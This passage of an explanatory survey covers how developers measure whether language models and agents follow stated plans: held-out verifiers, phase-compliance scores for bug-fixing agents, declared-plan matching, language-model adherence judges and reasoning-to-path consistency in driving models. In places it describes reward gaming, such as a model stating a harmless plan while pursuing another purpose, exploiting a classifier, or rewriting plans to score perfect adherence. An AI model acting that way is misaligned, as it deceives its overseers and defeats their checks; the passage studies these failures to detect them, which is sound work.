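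The difference shrinks if a developer treats the plan as evidence of the model's intentions. A model that had learned to write whatever plan earned a reward could state a harmless purpose while pursuing a different one. This would be harder to notice because the plan is short and has no surrounding text to contradict it.

A developer could use both approaches in a model that reasons freely before writing a plan. Graders would see the plan and the answer but not the reasoning, which a separate monitor could still read. Training would still affect the reasoning somewhat, because reasoning that led to a rewarded plan would become more likely, but no grader would reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

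### Checks kept out of training

Another safeguard is a held-out verifier, a check that is not used in the reward. The developer sets it aside before training and runs it on saved versions of the model. If the rewarded score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the model may be learning to satisfy the reward without improving in the intended way.

ACRE's reward favours making the same choice after the answer options are reordered. On MMVU, the rate of matching choices was 74.6% with ACRE and 49.8% with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments weren't part of the reward, rated the reasoning and answer as consistent in 82.8% of cases with ACRE and 79.7% with GRPO. The judged rate had less room to rise, but it closed only about 15% of the gap to 100%, while the rewarded measure closed about half. Someone who saw only the rewarded measure would overestimate how much the agreement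 between reasoning and answer had improved.

The held-out check should work differently from the rewarded one. A second language model with similar instructions may make the same mistakes as the first, such as accepting an opening apology as a refusal. Chen and colleagues used a reference model's probabilities for the reward and GPT-4.1's judgement for the evaluation. The human audit by Son and colleagues differs even more from the reward, but reading hundreds of outputs is too slow to repeat throughout training.

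The plan-editing test would be an especially good held-out check for committed plans. In the example of the model that always refuses, plan-answer consistency rises to 1, but editing the plan still has no effect on the answer. Having people label a sample of answers would separately test whether the model had learned to exploit the classifier.

A held-out verifier loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to choose between models. If a team trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, part of that score will reflect luck or a weakness in the verifier. Using one held-out verifier to choose the model and another to evaluate it would reduce this problem.

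## How is plan-following measured in agents that take many steps?

When a model writes one plan and one answer, a single label can record whether it followed the plan. An agent chooses an action, such as opening a file, observes the result and chooses again, often dozens of times. It might skip a step of its plan, do the steps in a different order or add one. It might also find out halfway through that the plan can't work, and rightly change it. Measures of plan adherence, which is how far an agent's actions carry out its plan, have to account for all of these cases.

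### Scoring a fixed plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured adherence in agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The agents' instructions contain a plan with four phases:

- Navigate: read the relevant files and locate the bug.
- Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validate: run new tests on the edited code.

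A program uses fixed rules to assign each action to a phase. A newly written test counts as reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the code, and as validation if it comes after. Running the project's existing tests is not part of the plan.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of planned phases, $m$ their number, and $S$ the set of phases that appear in the agent's actions. Let $i_k$ be the step at which planned phase $k$ first appears. The three scores are

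$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of numbers that rise when read from left to right. In one example, the plan was to navigate, write reproduction tests, patch and validate, and the agent first did these at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which has length 3, so the order score is 3/4.

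Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

The second and third rows of the table are cases from the paper, and neither agent fixed its bug. The overall values are calculated from the formula.

| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
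| All four phases, with reproduction first | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patching only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, plus the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Skipping a phase is penalized more than misplacing one because it lowers both coverage and order. The order score therefore can't be higher than coverage. However, one published pair of averages is 0.77 for order and 0.72 for coverage, so either a figure is wrong or the program doesn't quite follow the formula.

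The rules for labelling tests also make the order score a weak check on this plan, because they define reproduction as coming before patching and validation as coming after it. If all four phases appear, only navigation can be out of place, so the order score must be 1 or 0.75.

The last row of the table shows that fidelity penalises all additions to the plan, including good ones. Some agents ran the existing tests, and Liu and colleagues consider this step useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

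To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 320 actions without seeing the program's choices. Agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.99. But the sample contained only the first action from each of the four planned phases, so it provides little evidence of how well the program recognises actions outside the plan.

### Does following the plan help?

The study covers 21,120 trajectories, each the full sequence of an agent's actions on one task. They come from four models under eight plan settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with phases added, one with the phases reordered, and one that repeats the standard plan every five steps.

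Under the standard plan, compliance was clearly related to success in only two of the models.

| Model | Runs with higher compliance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Successful | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Successful | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Successful | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Unsuccessful | 0.285 |

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was less likely to fix. Its compliance therefore partly reflected how hard the bug was, which can make following the plan look harmful. Early breakdowns can have the opposite effect, because a run that breaks down early neither completes the plan nor fixes the bug. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 349 runs, and many of these runs ended early.

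Changing the plan gives better evidence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, although the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. These two still went through most of the standard phases without it, presumably because they had learned the routine in training. So a high compliance score doesn't by itself show that an agent obeyed its instructions. Running the agent without the plan gives a baseline, much as chance agreement does for PAC.

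The instructions did affect these two models, which wrote reproduction tests less consistently when the plan omitted that phase than when they had no plan. Success also fell, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. Compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't explain the improvement in the other three.

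Following the plan sometimes caused the agent to fail. Across three repetitions, Devstral-small consistently failed on 16 bugs with the standard plan but fixed them without it. The same was true of 7 bugs for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 for each of the other two. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the agent wrote a reproduction test as the plan required, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have memorized the solution in training.

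For these reasons, Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal and as training feedback, but not as something to maximise.

### Plans that agents declare

In that study the developer supplied the plan, but many agents write their own. An agent that departs from a plan supplied by a user or developer may be disobeying an instruction, or it may have found a better way. If the agent departs from a plan it declared itself, the plan was a poor forecast, and anyone who approved the task after reading the plan approved something other than what the agent did. A declared plan corresponds more closely to a committed plan than a supplied one does, but it is harder to score because the steps differ from task to task.

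*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested three models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan, which was added to the input of a generic executor, the ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The loop did not force the agent to follow the plan. A program then tried to match each executable step to an action, in the declared order. It allowed extra actions between steps but failed the whole plan if any step was unmatched. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that passed.

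| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's main result is that agents kept the declared structure in only 22–45% of trajectories on the first three benchmarks. That range leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper treats WebArena's higher rates as an exception caused by short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but its own table gives WebArena averages of 5.1 to 6.7. Those plans are no shorter than the ones on Mind2Web or SWE-bench, so plan length doesn't explain the higher rates.

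Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8–21.4% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable with an all-or-nothing score, because every extra step is another chance to fail. DeepSeek followed 36.7% of the four- and five-step plans. If its chance of carrying out each step stayed the same, it would follow about 23% of plans with six or seven steps. It followed 21.4%, so it may have been no less reliable per step on longer plans. The same calculation predicts about 36% for Gemma, but it followed only 4.8%, so it did become less reliable per step.

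People also disagree about whether an agent has kept to a plan. Two annotators who judged the same 100 ALFWorld trajectories agreed on 71, with a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages therefore depend on a judgement that people often dispute. In one published trajectory, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa before fetching a second one. The agent picked up the first pillow, immediately tried to take the second, put the first on the sofa and then went back for the second. Under the program's rules, the early attempt would count as a harmless extra action, but a stricter reader might call it a departure from the plan.

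### Did plan-following produce the gains?

The same paper replaces the generic executor with four specialized ones. The predefined executor carries out a fixed list of steps. The sequential executor revises the remaining steps as it goes. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The search executor tries several plans and uses a language model to choose the best result. Success rose substantially, and the paper attributes the largest gains to plan execution.

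Predefined is the simplest test of this claim because it enforces a plan without adding revision, workers or several attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | Generic executor with a plan | Predefined | Best special executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (Search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 (Search) |
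| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 (Hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (Hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (Hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 (Hierarchical) |

Enforcing a fixed plan produced less than a fifth of DeepSeek's total gain on either benchmark, but about three quarters or more of Gemma's. On WebArena, DeepSeek completed 37.2% of tasks with the fixed plan instead of 47.2%.

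Search has the advantage of several attempts, so as a control, the researchers ran the generic executor without a plan three times per task and had the same judge choose a result. DeepSeek completed 52.6% of ALFWorld tasks this way, compared with 91.8% with Search, so extra attempts alone don't explain its gain. They explain more of Qwen's gain, since its control reached 66.4% and at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 75.8% of tasks.

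The SWE-bench results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Hierarchical fixed the most bugs, yet it completed only 16% of its planned steps with DeepSeek and 27% with Qwen. Sequential completed all of its planned steps but fixed fewer bugs with both models. Dividing up the work probably helped, even though the agent left most of the plan undone.

The paper also doesn't directly compare adherence between the two kinds of executor. It doesn't apply the matching program to the special executors because their software starts the steps in order, and the paper treats that order as guaranteed. But a record that a step started doesn't show that the agent finished it. One could test whether the plan's content matters by giving a special executor the plan from a different task. If success barely changed, the gain would come from the executor's structure instead.

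### Judging adherence with a language model

Rules for matching actions to steps have to be written anew for each kind of task. A language model can read the plan and the trajectory directly. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose a framework of goal, plan and action, with a separate judge for each way in which the three can come apart. Three of the judges deal with the main links:

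- Goal fulfilment: the actions achieved what the user wanted.
- Plan quality: the plan was a good way to reach the goal.
- Plan adherence: the actions followed the plan.

Others check the choice and use of tools, logical consistency and efficiency.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on trajectories from a multi-agent research assistant. One person scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 and another checked the scores. On 59 test trajectories, the adherence judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.917. When 1 and 2 were counted as the same score, the judge matched the human score 86.4% of the time. Both figures were the highest or nearly the highest of any judge. The judge's scores were fairly consistent across five runs on the same trajectories, with a reliability coefficient of 0.827, where 1 is perfect agreement.

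The judge was less precise about individual errors. Annotators marked 281 errors in the test trajectories and classed 65 of them as adherence failures. Of those 65, 52 were high-impact, compared with 129 of all 281. The judge found 89.2% of the 65, but only 52.3% of the errors it flagged as adherence failures belonged to that class. Jia and colleagues suggest that incomplete annotations and the small size of the class explain the low precision. Another explanation is possible, because the published rates match counts of 58 adherence failures found, 7 missed and 53 false alarms, all among the 281 marked errors. If those counts are right, the false alarms were real errors that annotators had put in other classes, and the judge had trouble telling adherence failures from other kinds of error.

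An adherence judge also needs an explicit plan. Jia and colleagues omitted this judge when evaluating a coding agent and a data-analysis agent because the agents' records contained no such plans.

### From justification to path in driving models

A driving model's plan is in words, but its action is a path on the road. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images into movements. The paper's model first describes the scene, then justifies a manoeuvre, names it and outputs a series of points to drive through. For instance, it might describe a fallen tree, explain that the next lane is clear, name a lane change and output a path into that lane.

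An annotator first looked at 200 scenes and compared the reasoning of Alpamayo, an existing driving model, before and after reinforcement learning. The model's path often became more accurate even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They checked five links for their own model, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Four people labelled 100 examples, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87–95% of them, depending on the link. The table gives the percentage of consistent outputs on driving scenes from Germany for a fine-tuned model and two versions with further reinforcement learning.

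| Link | Fine-tuned | Rewarded for path accuracy | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Scene description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Justification and named manoeuvre | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Named manoeuvre and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| All five links | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

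The justification nearly always matched the named manoeuvre, but the fine-tuned model's path matched it only 60% of the time. Checking only the words would have missed most of the mismatches. A software agent could similarly announce "now I'll run the tests" and then edit a file, so adherence scores should use the agent's actions.

Rewarding consistency made the path about 4% less accurate than rewarding accuracy alone. The gain in consistency may be somewhat inflated, because the reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also judged the results.

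Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 scenes to add a hazard such as a fire or a falling cyclist. In one, the model rewarded only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but produced a path that sped up. The model rewarded for consistency recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the other models, too few to establish a difference. Editing scenes is still a useful test because it shows whether the reasoning and the path change together. Foutter and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

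### When the plan should change

Agents often have to plan with incomplete information. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) points out that some prerequisites aren't in the instructions and become visible only during the task. An agent should then keep its final goal and change the steps towards it. The paper's method checks the current subgoal when the agent adopts it, after a failed action and after an important change in the environment. It distinguishes a subgoal that no longer serves the final goal from one that still does but is blocked, because they call for different changes.

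*Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) gives its planner three examples of good reasons to replan: a wrong approach, invalid parameters and missing prerequisites. All three are problems with the plan. An agent has no such reason if it drops a validation step because the conversation has become long and the plan has lost its influence, even if the task succeeds.

How often an agent needs to replan also depends on how far ahead it commits. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) names limited commitment as one of three requirements for coherent planning over many steps. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two strategies in simulated buildings whose layout the agent couldn't see in advance. Some agents guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed. Others planned only as far as they could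 see, and had similar success rates. In a navigation task, the agents that guessed made many more failed attempts, but they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had useful statistics about the layout.

The cautious agents would score higher on adherence, because a plan that covers only the next room rarely needs changing, while the others abandoned plans built on guesses. Neither strategy was better overall, so adherence scores are comparable only between agents that commit to plans of similar length.

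The measures also differ greatly in how they treat a justified change. The last row comes from *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), which evaluates the revised plans of agents that use websites.

| Measure | Effect of a justified change |
|---|---|
| Compliance formula of Liu and colleagues | None within a phase, but the score falls if the agent skips, adds or reorders a phase |
| Matching program in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* | The plan fails if the change drops or reorders a step |
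| Adherence judge in the same paper | No penalty if the agent explicitly revised the plan and followed the new one |
| Judges of Jia and colleagues | Adherence uses the revised plan, and the plan-quality judge checks whether it deals with the reason for the change |
| Driving links of Foutter and colleagues | None, because each path is compared with the reasoning written alongside it |
| Evaluation of web agents | Depends on whether the new plan is closer to a human-written one and leads to more success |

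The matching program can even fail an agent for using its plan sensibly. In one ALFWorld trajectory, the agent's plan for finding a tomato listed two possible places, the fridge and the countertop. The agent looked in the fridge, then found the tomato on the countertop. No agent could carry out both alternatives in full, so none could satisfy a rule that requires every step. The paper acknowledges that plans with alternatives aren't comparable with single lists of steps.

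Scoring against the revised plan avoids this kind of mistake, but it allows an agent that rewrites its plan before every action to have perfect adherence without having committed to anything. This may partly explain why the Sequential executor, which keeps updating its remaining steps, completed 100% of them on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench.

Logging every version of the plan would help close the loophole. Suppose an agent declares six steps, finds after the second that a file is missing, replaces the third step and completes the revised plan. Its adherence is 5/6 by the original plan and 6/6 by the revised one. Reporting both scores and the number of revisions would distinguish this agent from one that replaced all six steps and also scored 6/6 on its latest plan. A reviewer or a judge could then check that the agent wrote each revision before acting on it, gave a reason that matches something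 it had observed, and kept the user's goal.
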